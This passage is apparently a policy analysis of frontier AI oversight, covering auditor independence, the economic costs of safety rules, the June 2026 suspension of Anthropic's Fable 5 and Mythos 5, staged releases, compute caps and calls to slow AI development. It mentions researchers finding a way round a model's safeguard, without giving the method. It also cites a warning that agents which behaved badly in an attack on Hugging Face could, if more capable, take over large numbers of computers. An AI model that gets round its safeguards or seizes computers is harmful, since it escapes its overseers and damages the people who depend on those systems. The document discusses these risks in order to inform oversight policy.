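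In his September essay on slowing the frontier, Dario Amodei proposed that developers let outside evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match Anthropic's commitment. According to Lorica, Anthropic has already begun giving researchers from METR access similar to an employee's. Of all the proposals, this one would do the most to narrow the information gap, because an embedded evaluator could follow a training run, read the logs of near misses and question the engineers long before a release. But the developer decides whom to let in, and without a law it can end the arrangement at any time.

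### Who chooses the auditor and who pays

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Outside check on the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois law | Developer | Developer | Rules on publishing the results |
| Federal draft of June 2026 | Developer, from a licensed list | Developer | CAISI licenses and supervises |
| White House accord | Developer | Developer | None specified |
| Regulatory market | Developer, from a licensed list | Developer | Government can revoke the licence |
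| Body modelled on FINRA | The industry body | Developers, through fees | A public agency, if Congress creates one |
| Embedded evaluators | Developer | No fixed rule | None specified |

In all but one of these arrangements, the developer chooses who will check it. An auditor that wants to keep its client, or win others, has a reason to be lenient. (A draft bill that Anthropic shared privately with lawmakers would also have let companies pay their evaluators.)

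Credit rating agencies had the same problem before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and Lorica recalls that many risky mortgage-backed securities got top grades. He would prefer something closer to Underwriters Laboratories, which has tested the safety of electrical goods for more than a century. Manufacturers pay for those tests too, so an audit can be sound even when the client pays for it. But an engineer can test a toaster against a detailed published standard, and anyone who doubts the result can buy the same toaster and repeat the test. Frontier AI audits have no comparable standard, and outsiders can't buy an unreleased model to repeat the test.

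### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on this conflict of interest comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, plants that could pollute heavily have had to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the state's pollution regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, that tested a different system on 473 plants.

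The old system already had safeguards. The regulator recertified auditors every two years, limited each team to 15 plants a year and barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. It could also strike off auditors who filed false reports. Even so, plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

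Duflo and colleagues chose 233 plants at random for the new system and left 240 in the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The research team assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched those repeat readings. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

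Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, where they looked plausible. The new system made such false reports about 80% less likely. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one. Differences between firms cannot explain this, so it is strong evidence that the incentives changed the auditors' behaviour.

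Plants also polluted less under the new system, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread in the readings. The reductions came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could have been due to chance. The dirtiest plants had the most to fear from an honest report, because when the regulator found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or ordered the power cut off in over 70% of cases.

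Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought $7,300 in benefits. They introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each change contributed. Auditors reported much more pollution once the accuracy payments began, which suggests the payments mattered. But the payments began at the same time for every plant in the new system, so this evidence is weaker.

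### How far the results carry over to AI

Duflo and colleagues think the underlying conflict of interest exists in every market for outside audits, though they warn that their results may not apply to other industries. The most useful lesson for frontier AI may be about licensing, because Gujarat already certified its auditors, limited how long they could serve a client and threatened to decertify those who cheated, and they still filed false reports. So California's register and the licences in the federal draft would probably not be enough while developers choose and pay the auditors.

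American accounting law changed in a similar way after the scandals of the early 2000s. Congress created a body that decides who may audit listed companies, investigates auditors and fines them. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission also asked Congress to make companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not. Companies still choose and pay the firms that audit them.

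The accuracy checks are harder to apply to AI than the lesson about licensing. Two technicians can sample the same pipe ten days apart and compare both results with a legal limit, but two honest experts may disagree about whether a developer's safety plan is good enough. Giving auditors a bonus for accuracy would be unfair if nobody knew the right answer, and it could push them to write whatever they expected the second expert to say.

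Parts of an AI audit would be easier to repeat. A second team could rerun a sample of the tests, confirm that the developer had kept the logs it promised, or try to reach the internet from inside a training system. For the reruns to be fair, the developer would have to preserve the exact version of the model that the auditor tested. These checks would catch an auditor who had skipped the work, which seems to have been the main problem in Gujarat, but would be less likely to catch one who had done the work and then excused a weak plan.

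Paying auditors centrally looks fairly easy to copy. Illinois will charge large developers a fee, and a state could collect a larger fee to pay auditors a fixed rate. The rate would have to cover a thorough audit. In Gujarat, competition had pushed the price of audits below the cost of doing the work, and the same could happen in AI if developers could shop for the cheapest certificate.

Random assignment would be harder because few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, whereas Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. Some of these organisations have also worked for developers, and a developer might reasonably refuse to open its training systems to an auditor that also advises a rival. The government could let each developer reject one or two auditors, then choose at random from the rest. Auditors would also need time to understand a company's systems, and Duflo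 and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year in such cases.

Longer assignments would bring auditors closer to the people they check, and embedded evaluators would be closer still. Duflo and colleagues mention research suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. More hopefully, auditors in their own experiment became more honest when the incentives changed. But a Gujarat auditor spent only about three days a year at each plant, so the experiment provides little evidence about someone who works beside the same engineers every day.

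Honest audits reduced pollution in Gujarat because the regulator acted on the worst results. AI developers may face no similar threat of punishment. Under the federal draft, a developer could have ignored its auditor's advice unless the audit also revealed a breach of the law. Accurate audits would still inform the government and perhaps the public, but they might not make any model safer.

Legal liability could give auditors more reason to be strict, because courts would make them pay for harm that a competent audit would have prevented. But a small non-profit could not pay for $1 billion of damage, so damages beyond what it owned would not deter it any further. Insurance could cover larger sums, and insurers would then have their own reason to demand honest audits. Lorica doubts that such a market would work yet, because insurers have little historical data for pricing the risk. He adds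 that courts would have trouble telling a fault in the model from a mistake by the company that built a product with it.

### Supervising the auditors

Outside auditors reduce the number of experts a government needs, but someone still has to check the auditors. Coglianese and Lazer describe this as a second layer of the same problem. Officials have to find out whether the company broke the rules and, if it did, whether the auditor should have noticed.

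The Department of Agriculture's experience shows that having inspectors on site is not enough. It had inspectors at every meat and poultry plant under its authority, but they could judge only whether a plant followed its safety plan. They lacked the training to judge whether the plan would control microbes. Officials in the two largest inspection offices said it could take up to five more years for experts to review all the plans in their areas. Until its review, a plant would operate under a plan that no expert had checked, and a plant that later changed its plan might wait years for another review.

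Officials could easily read every frontier AI developer's safety plan before it took effect, because there are only five to ten developers. A similar American rule on chemical accidents covers more than 25,000 facilities, too many for officials to approve every plan in advance. Canada approves fish processors' plans in advance, whereas the US Food and Drug Administration, which has fewer resources for the job, looks at American processors' plans only during inspections. Advance approval would let officials reject AI safety plans that promised too little, so a developer that offered only a 10-run test would have to offer more.

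A rough calculation shows how many people this might take. Suppose ten developers each have two audits a year, and that a full audit takes ten people eight weeks. The 20 audits would need 1,600 person-weeks, or about 35 full-time staff at 46 working weeks a year. If three officials can recheck an audit in four weeks, rechecking all 20 would take 240 person-weeks, or about five full-time staff. (All of these numbers except the six-month interval are invented.)

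Even CAISI's present budget would allow five people to check auditors, although they would have less time to test models. But they would have to be at least as good as the auditors they were checking. Audit firms could offer them higher salaries, as developers already do, and an official who hoped to join a firm later might be reluctant to embarrass it.

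## How much safety rules slow development

A developer that has to hire an outside auditor pays a fee, may have to postpone a release until the auditor finishes, and may decide that some projects are no longer worth starting. The fee is the easiest of these effects to estimate, but it probably matters least to a frontier developer.

### What each cost slows

Developers spend compliance money on auditors, lawyers, security and paperwork. This spending slows capability research only if the money, or the engineers' time, would otherwise have gone to research. Engineers are scarcer than money, since someone who can test a model for dangerous abilities can often help to improve one.

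Delaying a model's release mainly delays sales. The developer can continue its research in the meantime, and its staff can use the finished model to build the next one. A rule that applies only at release may therefore delay customers' access without slowing frontier development. The order that suspended Anthropic's newest models for 18 days in June also restricted access rather than training. A long delay would eventually affect research too, because sales help to pay for chips.

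A rule that applies before training can delay research directly, because a developer that has not yet complied must postpone the training run. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to set up safety protocols, cybersecurity protections and a way to shut the model down fully before they began training it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. SB 53 instead concentrates on deployment.

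Safety rules can lead companies to drop projects before they start. This effect is the hardest to measure because these projects leave little trace. It can slow research if the company gives up a training run, or sales if it gives up a product. The loss can be permanent, unlike a delay in releasing a model. Some of these projects may be ones the rules were meant to prevent.

### Two illustrations

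Suppose a yearly audit costs $5 million. That is 1% of revenue for a company earning $500 million, the level above which SB 53's extra duties begin, and about 0.01% for a company earning $47 billion. For a start-up earning $20 million, it is a quarter of revenue, which is a good reason to exempt small companies.

Suppose a developer finishes a model every 120 days and must then wait 30 days to release it. The wait is a quarter as long as the release cycle, but it delays the next model only if the developer stops other work while waiting.

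| Policy | First release | Second release | Third release |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wait | Day 120 | Day 240 | Day 360 |
| 30-day wait, other work continues | Day 150 | Day 270 | Day 390 |
| 30-day wait, all work stops | Day 150 | Day 300 | Day 450 |

If a company continues its other work while safety rules hold up a release, each model comes out 30 days late, but the company releases just as many per year. If all work stops, the delay grows with every model and the company releases a fifth fewer per year. Most developers would probably be much closer to the first case, since only some of their staff work on any one release.

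Even a wait that does not slow research can cost far more than an audit. A company with $47 billion in annual sales takes in about $3.9 billion in 30 days. If a new model would have raised that by 10%, a 30-day wait costs the company about $390 million in sales, enough to pay for 77 of the audits in the first illustration.

### Phone apps after GDPR

The best-known evidence on projects that never start comes from GDPR, the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janßen, Kesler and colleagues tracked which of 4.1 million apps appeared in and disappeared from Google's Play Store each quarter from 2016 to 2019.

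The number of apps leaving the store jumped from about 100,000 a quarter to 600,000 as the law took effect. About a third of the available apps left, but they accounted for only 3.3% of usage. The fall in new apps probably mattered more. The number of new apps dropped by 47.2%, and the share of usage that went to each new group of apps dropped by almost as much, 45.3%. This suggests that developers could not predict which apps would succeed, so the law prevented popular apps as well as unpopular ones. Janßen and colleagues estimate, using a model of the market, that users would eventually lose 32% of the benefit they got from apps, not counting any benefit from better privacy.

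The study's main weakness is that it has no control group. GDPR affected developers all over the world, so the study mostly compares the periods before and after the law. In the following year, 42.1% of apps from EU developers left the store, while the share for six countries outside the EU ranged from 37.7% to 50%. Janßen and colleagues take these similar rates as a sign of the law's global reach, but the figures would look much the same if something other than GDPR had caused the exits.

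A 2022 critique from the University of Oxford suggests that some apps may have disappeared because Google was removing outdated and low-quality ones around the time of GDPR. Google's store lost 116,654 apps on a single day in March 2018, almost two months before the law took effect. Apple's store lost only about a tenth of its apps after the law, similar to its losses beforehand. The original study therefore probably overstates how many apps left because of GDPR.

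Its figure for new apps is more convincing, because entry also fell by about half in Apple's store, where Google's clean-up can't explain the drop. But entry started to fall before the law took effect, perhaps because developers were preparing for it or because the app market was already slowing.

Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German app developers in 2019. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already built. The survey is more direct evidence of abandoned projects, but it relies on developers' own explanations and leaves out those who had gone out of business.

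### French companies just below 50 employees

France imposes extra labour rules on companies with 50 or more employees. These companies must, for example, set up a health and safety committee and a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll. *The impact of regulation on innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) used this threshold to study whether companies innovate less when growth would bring them under more rules.

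Aghion and colleagues found a sharp drop in the share of innovative companies just below the 50-employee threshold. Since those companies might differ from others in ways unrelated to the rules, the researchers also looked at what happened when demand grew in the countries each company exported to. Companies generally innovated more, but those just below the threshold responded much less. This is stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison, because companies of different sizes faced similar changes in demand while the rules affected them differently.

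Aghion and colleagues then used a model to estimate that, across the whole economy, the rules acted like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduced innovation by about 5.7%, enough to lower yearly growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. Only incremental patents declined, because a company with a major invention could expect to grow well past 50 employees, so the cost of crossing the threshold mattered less.

GDPR may have had the opposite effect. *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation* (Meyers and de Streel, 2026) cites research suggesting that GDPR discouraged radical innovation and moved resources towards incremental improvements. The kind of innovation that suffers therefore seems to depend on the rule, so it is risky to apply either result to AI.

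### Why frontier developers may react differently

Most of the apps that left Google's store had few users, so even a modest cost could make them not worth keeping. A frontier model can cost more than $100 million to train, so its developer would be unlikely to abandon it over a $5 million audit. GDPR also made some apps less profitable by restricting how developers could use personal data. In the German survey, 38% of developers that relied on advertising reported lower revenue. A duty to publish a safety framework doesn't restrict what a developer can sell in the same way.

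A French company could avoid the extra rules by staying at 49 employees, but a frontier developer would have to give up almost all of its business to keep its revenue below $500 million and avoid SB 53's extra duties. It might more plausibly keep a training run just under the compute threshold.

Time probably matters more to frontier developers than to most companies in these studies, because a month's delay could let a rival release a better model first. The finding about unpredictable success may also apply to AI. If researchers can't tell which experiments will lead to a better model, a rule that discourages experiments will sometimes prevent a valuable one. Small AI companies resemble the app developers much more closely than frontier developers do, so a rule with a threshold low enough to cover them could drive some out of business even if it hardly affected OpenAI or Anthropic.

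### Cost estimates for AI rules

There is very little direct evidence on the cost of frontier AI rules. Many of the available figures measure costs to governments, and several come from people with a stake in the outcome.

The California Legislature's fiscal analysis of SB 53 covers costs to the state, such as an "unknown but potentially significant" cost for enforcing the whistleblower protections, but it doesn't estimate what developers would pay. According to a press release from State Senator Wiener, the bill's sponsor, SB 53 wrote into law safety commitments that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made voluntarily. If so, those companies would have had few new costs, but Wiener was trying to get the bill passed and had a reason to present it that way. Even a company that had already made these promises can no longer drop them if a rival moves faster, because they are now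 law.

An analysis for a committee of the California State Assembly called the requirements of the earlier bill, SB 1047, "not onerous", partly because of the bill's $100 million minimum for computing costs. That shows developers could afford to comply, but not how long compliance would have delayed them. Fines under SB 1047 could have reached 10% of the cost of computing for a first violation and 30% for later ones, or $10 million and $30 million for a $100 million training run. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation.

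The state's nonpartisan Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) estimated that a proposed commission to oversee certain frontier AI companies would cost the state tens of millions of dollars a year, mostly covered by fees, assessments and penalties. If the commission cost $30 million a year and ten developers split the bill equally, each would pay $3 million a year. The office said it was "uncertain" whether companies would change their research or investment in response.

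*The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill* (Rinehart, 2025) estimates that another California bill, AB 1018, would cost a company $2 million to $6 million over ten years. Rinehart, a critic of the bill, produced the estimate with four language models. AB 1018 dealt with automated decisions in ordinary businesses, not frontier safety. Even the higher figure averages $600,000 a year, or 0.12% of a $500 million annual revenue.

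### European launches, patents and investment

Technology companies have blamed EU rules for restricting what they offer in Europe. *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* (Tomić and Dragičević, 2026) cites 2024 news reports in which Elon Musk named GDPR as the reason X limited its use of Europeans' data to train AI. Meta and Apple made similar complaints about how EU rules affected the release of multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, and consumer AI features.

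All three companies stood to gain from looser rules, and a company can have other reasons for holding back a product, such as the cost of adapting it. The complaints predate the AI Act's duties for frontier developers, which began in August 2025, so they aren't evidence of the effect of those duties. A company that skips a European launch loses sales there but can continue the same research.

Tomić and Dragičević looked for effects on innovation itself in 4.7 million applications to the European Patent Office. They compared the EU with the United States and other countries before and after GDPR, the AI Act and the Green Deal, a package of climate policies. EU innovation did not fall in absolute terms after any of the three, and the EU did better than the United States in AI patents. They call the evidence that EU regulation suppresses innovation "surprisingly thin".

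This result is also weak evidence about frontier safety rules. Patent applications normally become public 18 months after filing, so a database released in February 2026 would contain few applications from after August 2024, when the AI Act entered into force. The study could detect how companies reacted while the law was being written, but hardly any effect of complying with it. The EU was subsidising chips and AI research in those years, which may have hidden some harm from the law. Patents are also an incomplete measure of AI progress, because a developer can train a better model without filing one.

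Investment totals can also mislead, because very large deals make up about 73% of the value of global AI investment, according to *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026). If one company raised money in January instead of December, the change in annual totals could look like the effect of a new law.

### Bradford's "false choice"

In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), the legal scholar Anu Bradford argues that governments can regulate technology and still have a successful technology industry. She accepts that Europe is far behind the United States. European companies account for less than 4% of the market value of the world's 70 largest platforms, compared with 73% for American ones. But she attributes the gap mainly to causes other than digital rules.

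Bradford argues that European start-ups struggle to expand across a fragmented market and to raise money in underdeveloped capital markets. Bradford also argues that harsh bankruptcy laws discourage founders from taking risks and that Europe does less than the United States to attract foreign talent. A later summary by Bradford adds less flexible labour markets. Tomić and Dragičević reach a similar conclusion with different methods. They estimate that strict regulation explains only about 2% of the gap between the EU and the United States in research spending as a share of the economy.

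The strongest reply is that a rule can do real damage even if it explains little of that gap. In a post on the blog Silicon Continent, a former member of the European Parliament collects evidence of this from GDPR. After the law took effect, the number of venture capital deals in the EU fell by 26.1% relative to the United States, and by more for young companies. Another study found that GDPR made storing data 20% more expensive for EU companies. Large companies could absorb such costs more easily, and Google's share of some markets grew. The post responds to Bradford's earlier work on how EU rules spread abroad, but its evidence also bears on her later argument.

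Both sides could be right. Reversing a 26.1% fall would increase the number of European deals by about 35%, which would matter a lot to start-ups. But Bradford reports that American companies invest six times as much in AI as European ones, so an increase of that size would leave most of the gap.

Meyers and de Streel take a middle position, arguing that the effect depends on how well a rule is designed. (Amazon, Microsoft and several public regulators were among the paper's supporters.) They favour clear goals, freedom over how to meet them and enough time to prepare. They also point out that regulation can help an industry, as when Nokia and Ericsson became world leaders in network equipment after Europe required a single mobile phone standard.

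California may eventually provide better evidence than comparisons between Europe and the United States, because a developer there had the same investors, bankruptcy laws and labour market before and after SB 53 took effect in January 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic both released major new models later that year, so the law did not stop frontier development. But nobody knows how many models they would have released without it, or how much sooner. If Wiener was right that SB 53 mostly required what companies had already promised, the lack of an obvious slowdown is also weak evidence of what a stricter law would do.

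## Suspensions, bans and pauses

SB 53 does not give California the power to take a model off the market. The US Commerce Department in effect took two of Anthropic's models off the market with a letter on 12 June 2026, and the suspension lasted 18 days. A narrower order was possible, but the people who knew enough to write one worked for the companies.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners who use it to defend computer systems. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government and UK AISI had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the release. Axios'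 *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had told officials about the release several times and that they had not objected.

On Thursday night Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a way round a safeguard. At least five other companies called officials. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. According to a source at the company, officials rang at 1 pm and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" that they did not explain.

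The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person", in any country, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not mention. Its older models stayed available.

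Two weeks of negotiation followed. On 26 June, Lutnick let a list of approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, an automated filter that checks requests and answers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) claims that the classifier blocks the researchers' technique in over 99% of cases.

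According to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, Anthropic also promised to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on standards for releases, and report malicious activity.

### The danger and the order

It is hard to tell which danger the order was meant to prevent. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in Dawn. Anthropic understood from talks with officials that they were worried about the safeguard. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported a suspicion that a China-linked group had already used Mythos. Anthropic's spokesperson said the White House had not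 raised this in their talks.

The right remedy depends on which of these accounts is correct. If the problem was a weak safeguard, Anthropic needed a better filter on Fable 5, and there was little reason to cut off Mythos 5's approved partners. If a foreign group had got in through one of those partners, Anthropic could have ended that partner's access. A source close to the company told Axios that it had done this before, without any threat of export controls, in a case involving a global telecoms company (*They screwed us*, 2026). If the worry was foreign armies in general, the government could have barred users in particular countries. Anthropic already prohibited access from China.

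The order reached much further than any of these remedies. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick cited a regulation about military intelligence users from a defined set of countries but applied it to every foreigner. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from the rest, so the order affected everyone. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that the rule on foreign employees could also lock out some of the researchers best placed to fix the problem.

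Commerce probably chose export law because it was quick. The department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately, without the public comment an ordinary rule requires. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that such letters don't need formal approval from other departments either, according to S&P Global (2026). Nobody had previously used export controls to restrict access to a frontier model.

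The legal basis for this is doubtful. Fable 5 users send questions to Anthropic's computers and get answers back, but never receive the model itself. Export rules have not traditionally treated remote use of software as an export. Rozenshtein notes that the House passed a bill in January to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

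Commerce could reply that giving a rival access to a model amounts to transferring it, because the rival can train its own model on the answers. But the existing rules on releases to foreigners inside the United States don't cover finished programs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the source code from them. Harvard Law Review's essay asks why the possibility of copying should matter for a model if it doesn't matter for a program. A company made a related argument in a lawsuit filed on 23 June, a week before Lutnick lifted the controls.

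The new filter ended the dispute. Specifying it required knowing how the researchers had got round the safeguard, which Amazon knew, and how the safeguard worked, which Anthropic knew. The government had Amazon's report, but by Anthropic's account the government offered only verbal evidence, and Lutnick's letter gave no technical detail. Even this narrow remedy blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding.

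### Whether officials had to act so fast

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, defended the order as a last resort. He said that a trusted partner had shown that Fable 5 could provide the "operability of a cyber weapon", that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. If Sacks was right about the danger, anyone with an account could have exploited the flaw during a few weeks of consultation. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue.

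If Sacks's account is accurate, the government first asked for a targeted remedy, then used a blunt one to get it. An official who can't write a technical fix can still stop everything until the developer writes one. This is a reasonable way for a government with little information to use its power if the danger is serious enough to justify the wait.

Anthropic disputed this, reporting that every other model it tested, including several weaker ones already on sale, could reproduce the most serious result in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion because it had just filed to list its shares. But Katie Moussouris, the head of a security company, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also signed a letter supporting Anthropic. The public evidence favours Anthropic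 on severity, although officials may have had classified information they could not share.

Four members of Congress from both parties asked Commerce for its technical evaluations and legal authority within a week, according to *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, 2026). Kessler later told a House committee that the government had assessed the risk itself.

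Part of the trouble was that nobody had agreed how bad a flaw must be before someone acts. No developer can make safeguards perfect at present, so Anthropic warned that recalling a model for any narrow flaw would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It has since proposed, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, to score each flaw on four points:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond what existing tools allow
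- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much skill and effort an attack still needs
- how easily other people could find the method

If Anthropic's tests were sound, the June flaw would score low on the first point. An official with such a scale could say in advance which scores justify a warning, a deadline or a recall. The scale would measure the flaws of the same companies that drafted it, so a government would need its own people to check the scores.

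The order may also make developers less willing to volunteer for tests, because doing so did not protect Anthropic. CEPA, a Washington think tank, objects that Commerce disabled a model within 24 hours of a corporate complaint even though the government had reviewed the model before launch. Anthropic's statement supported a power to block unsafe releases through a process set out in statute. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that Amodei had called for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party" two days before the letter.

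### GPT-5.6 and the approved customers

While Fable 5 was still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first such request before a release. OpenAI agreed and opened a preview to about 20 companies on 26 June, as Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported. CAISI ran further tests while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions. The general launch followed on 9 July, 13 days after the preview.

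A staged release is less disruptive than a recall, because some customers can use the model and nobody has to rebuild a product that depended on it. A flaw that appears in the first fortnight also reaches 20 companies instead of millions of people. But the government approved customers one by one and gave security as its only reason. "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers," Altman wrote, as CNA reported, though he thought extensive safety testing was not a bad idea. OpenAI wrote at the launch that this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

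According to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), a White House official denied that OpenAI had needed permission, because Trump's order of 2 June rules out mandatory licensing. But when a congressman asked what would make the next developer cooperate, Kessler said companies now know that his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

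### Moratoria, compute caps and limits on data centres

The measures of June acted on finished models. Other blunt measures act earlier, on training or on the computing that training needs.

| Measure | What stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension of a released model | Customers' use of it | Training of the next model |
| Staged release | Use by most customers | Training, and use by approved customers |
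| Moratorium on training | New runs above a stated level | Use of existing models |
| Cap on training compute | Runs larger than the cap | Smaller runs with better methods |
| Limit on data centres | New computing capacity | All work in existing data centres |

A moratorium temporarily forbids an activity. The best-known proposal is the 2023 open letter in which Elon Musk, Yoshua Bengio and others asked all developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. A law like this would probably have needed a compute threshold.

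A compute cap sets that threshold directly. It would slow progress without stopping it, because methods would keep improving. Suppose that each year the largest runs use 4 times as much compute, and better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds. The combined gain is 12-fold a year. With runs capped at today's size, only the 3-fold gain from better methods would remain, so a year of progress at the old rate would take log 12 ÷ log 3, or about 2.3 years.

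The next table shows how far in advance a government would have to impose the cap to delay a dangerous ability's arrival by one or two years. The last column assumes that methods improve 6-fold a year.

| | Methods improve 3-fold a year | Methods improve 6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed for a year of normal progress | 2.3 years | 1.8 years |
| Head start needed to gain one year | 9.5 months | 15.5 months |
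| Head start needed to gain two years | 19 months | 31 months |

A cap therefore has to be in place well before the danger arises, when the evidence for it is weakest. The calculation is crude. Researchers need large experiments to find some better methods, so a cap might also slow the discovery of those methods. But a cap on single training runs would not limit how many copies of a finished model a developer could use for research.

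Limits on data centres are slower to take effect and broader still. Texas paused grid approvals for data centres in August 2026. Whatever its purpose, such a pause delays computing capacity that would have opened months or years later, and leaves every existing data centre running. A developer can also build in another state or generate its own electricity. And an approval pause holds up data centres for bank payment systems as well as those for training frontier models.

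### The case for slowing down

On 28 July more than a thousand employees of frontier developers published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* gives the initial count, and the total soon passed 1,300. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to the software developer Simon Willison. They asked the US government to back international work on ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not specify when those ways should be used.

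The signatories turned to government because a company that slows down alone mostly loses customers to its rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all held back, but each one gains by going ahead whatever the others do. Fortune (2026) explained that a slowdown would need to hold every company to the same rules at the same time and let outsiders confirm that companies had actually slowed down.

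Amodei (2026) went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." His two reasons were AI systems' growing role in building their successors and the attack on Hugging Face. He warned that within six to twelve months, more capable agents that behaved as badly could take over large numbers of computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He argued that if slowing down gave developers "an extra year or two" before models reached critical abilities, they could use that time to make the models much safer.

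The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out the co-founder's plan to pace development without a halt. The plan is to embed evaluators in each company, establish common standards and limits among developers in democracies, and then try to coordinate with other governments, including China's. The developers could use the extra time to test, study what happens inside models and run their own operations more carefully.

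That argument works only if more care can fix the risk. The blogger thezvi doubts this in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but calls the best practice Anthropic aims for "woefully inadequate" for what comes next. For anyone who agrees, a year or two is too short. The AI Safety Newsletter reported that more than 50,000 people had signed a call from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at almost all mental work. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and the public strongly supported developing it.

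### The case against

Trump rejected Amodei's proposal within days. "Whoever wins AI wins," he said (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026).

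Zuckerberg's example is a better argument than Trump's slogan. If a developer can identify the dangerous model and hold it back, a general slowdown delays everything else for no gain. But holding back one model works only when the developer notices the danger and is willing to lose the sales. It also doesn't address Amodei's worry about the speed of the whole field.

Whether China would overtake the United States during a pause depends on the size of the American lead. If rivals kept the same pace, a one-year pause would leave American developers a year ahead if they had started two years ahead, but six months behind if they had started six months ahead. Alberto thinks that OpenAI and Anthropic are far enough ahead to be able to slow down, though he doubts that this will happen. Amodei would protect the lead by restricting exports of advanced chips, guarding models against theft and stopping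 foreign companies from using the models' answers to copy them. In Lawfare, Alvin Graylin and Jon Rosenwasser argue that export controls can't stop frontier AI from spreading. If they are right, the lead is less secure than it would have to be for Amodei's plan to work.

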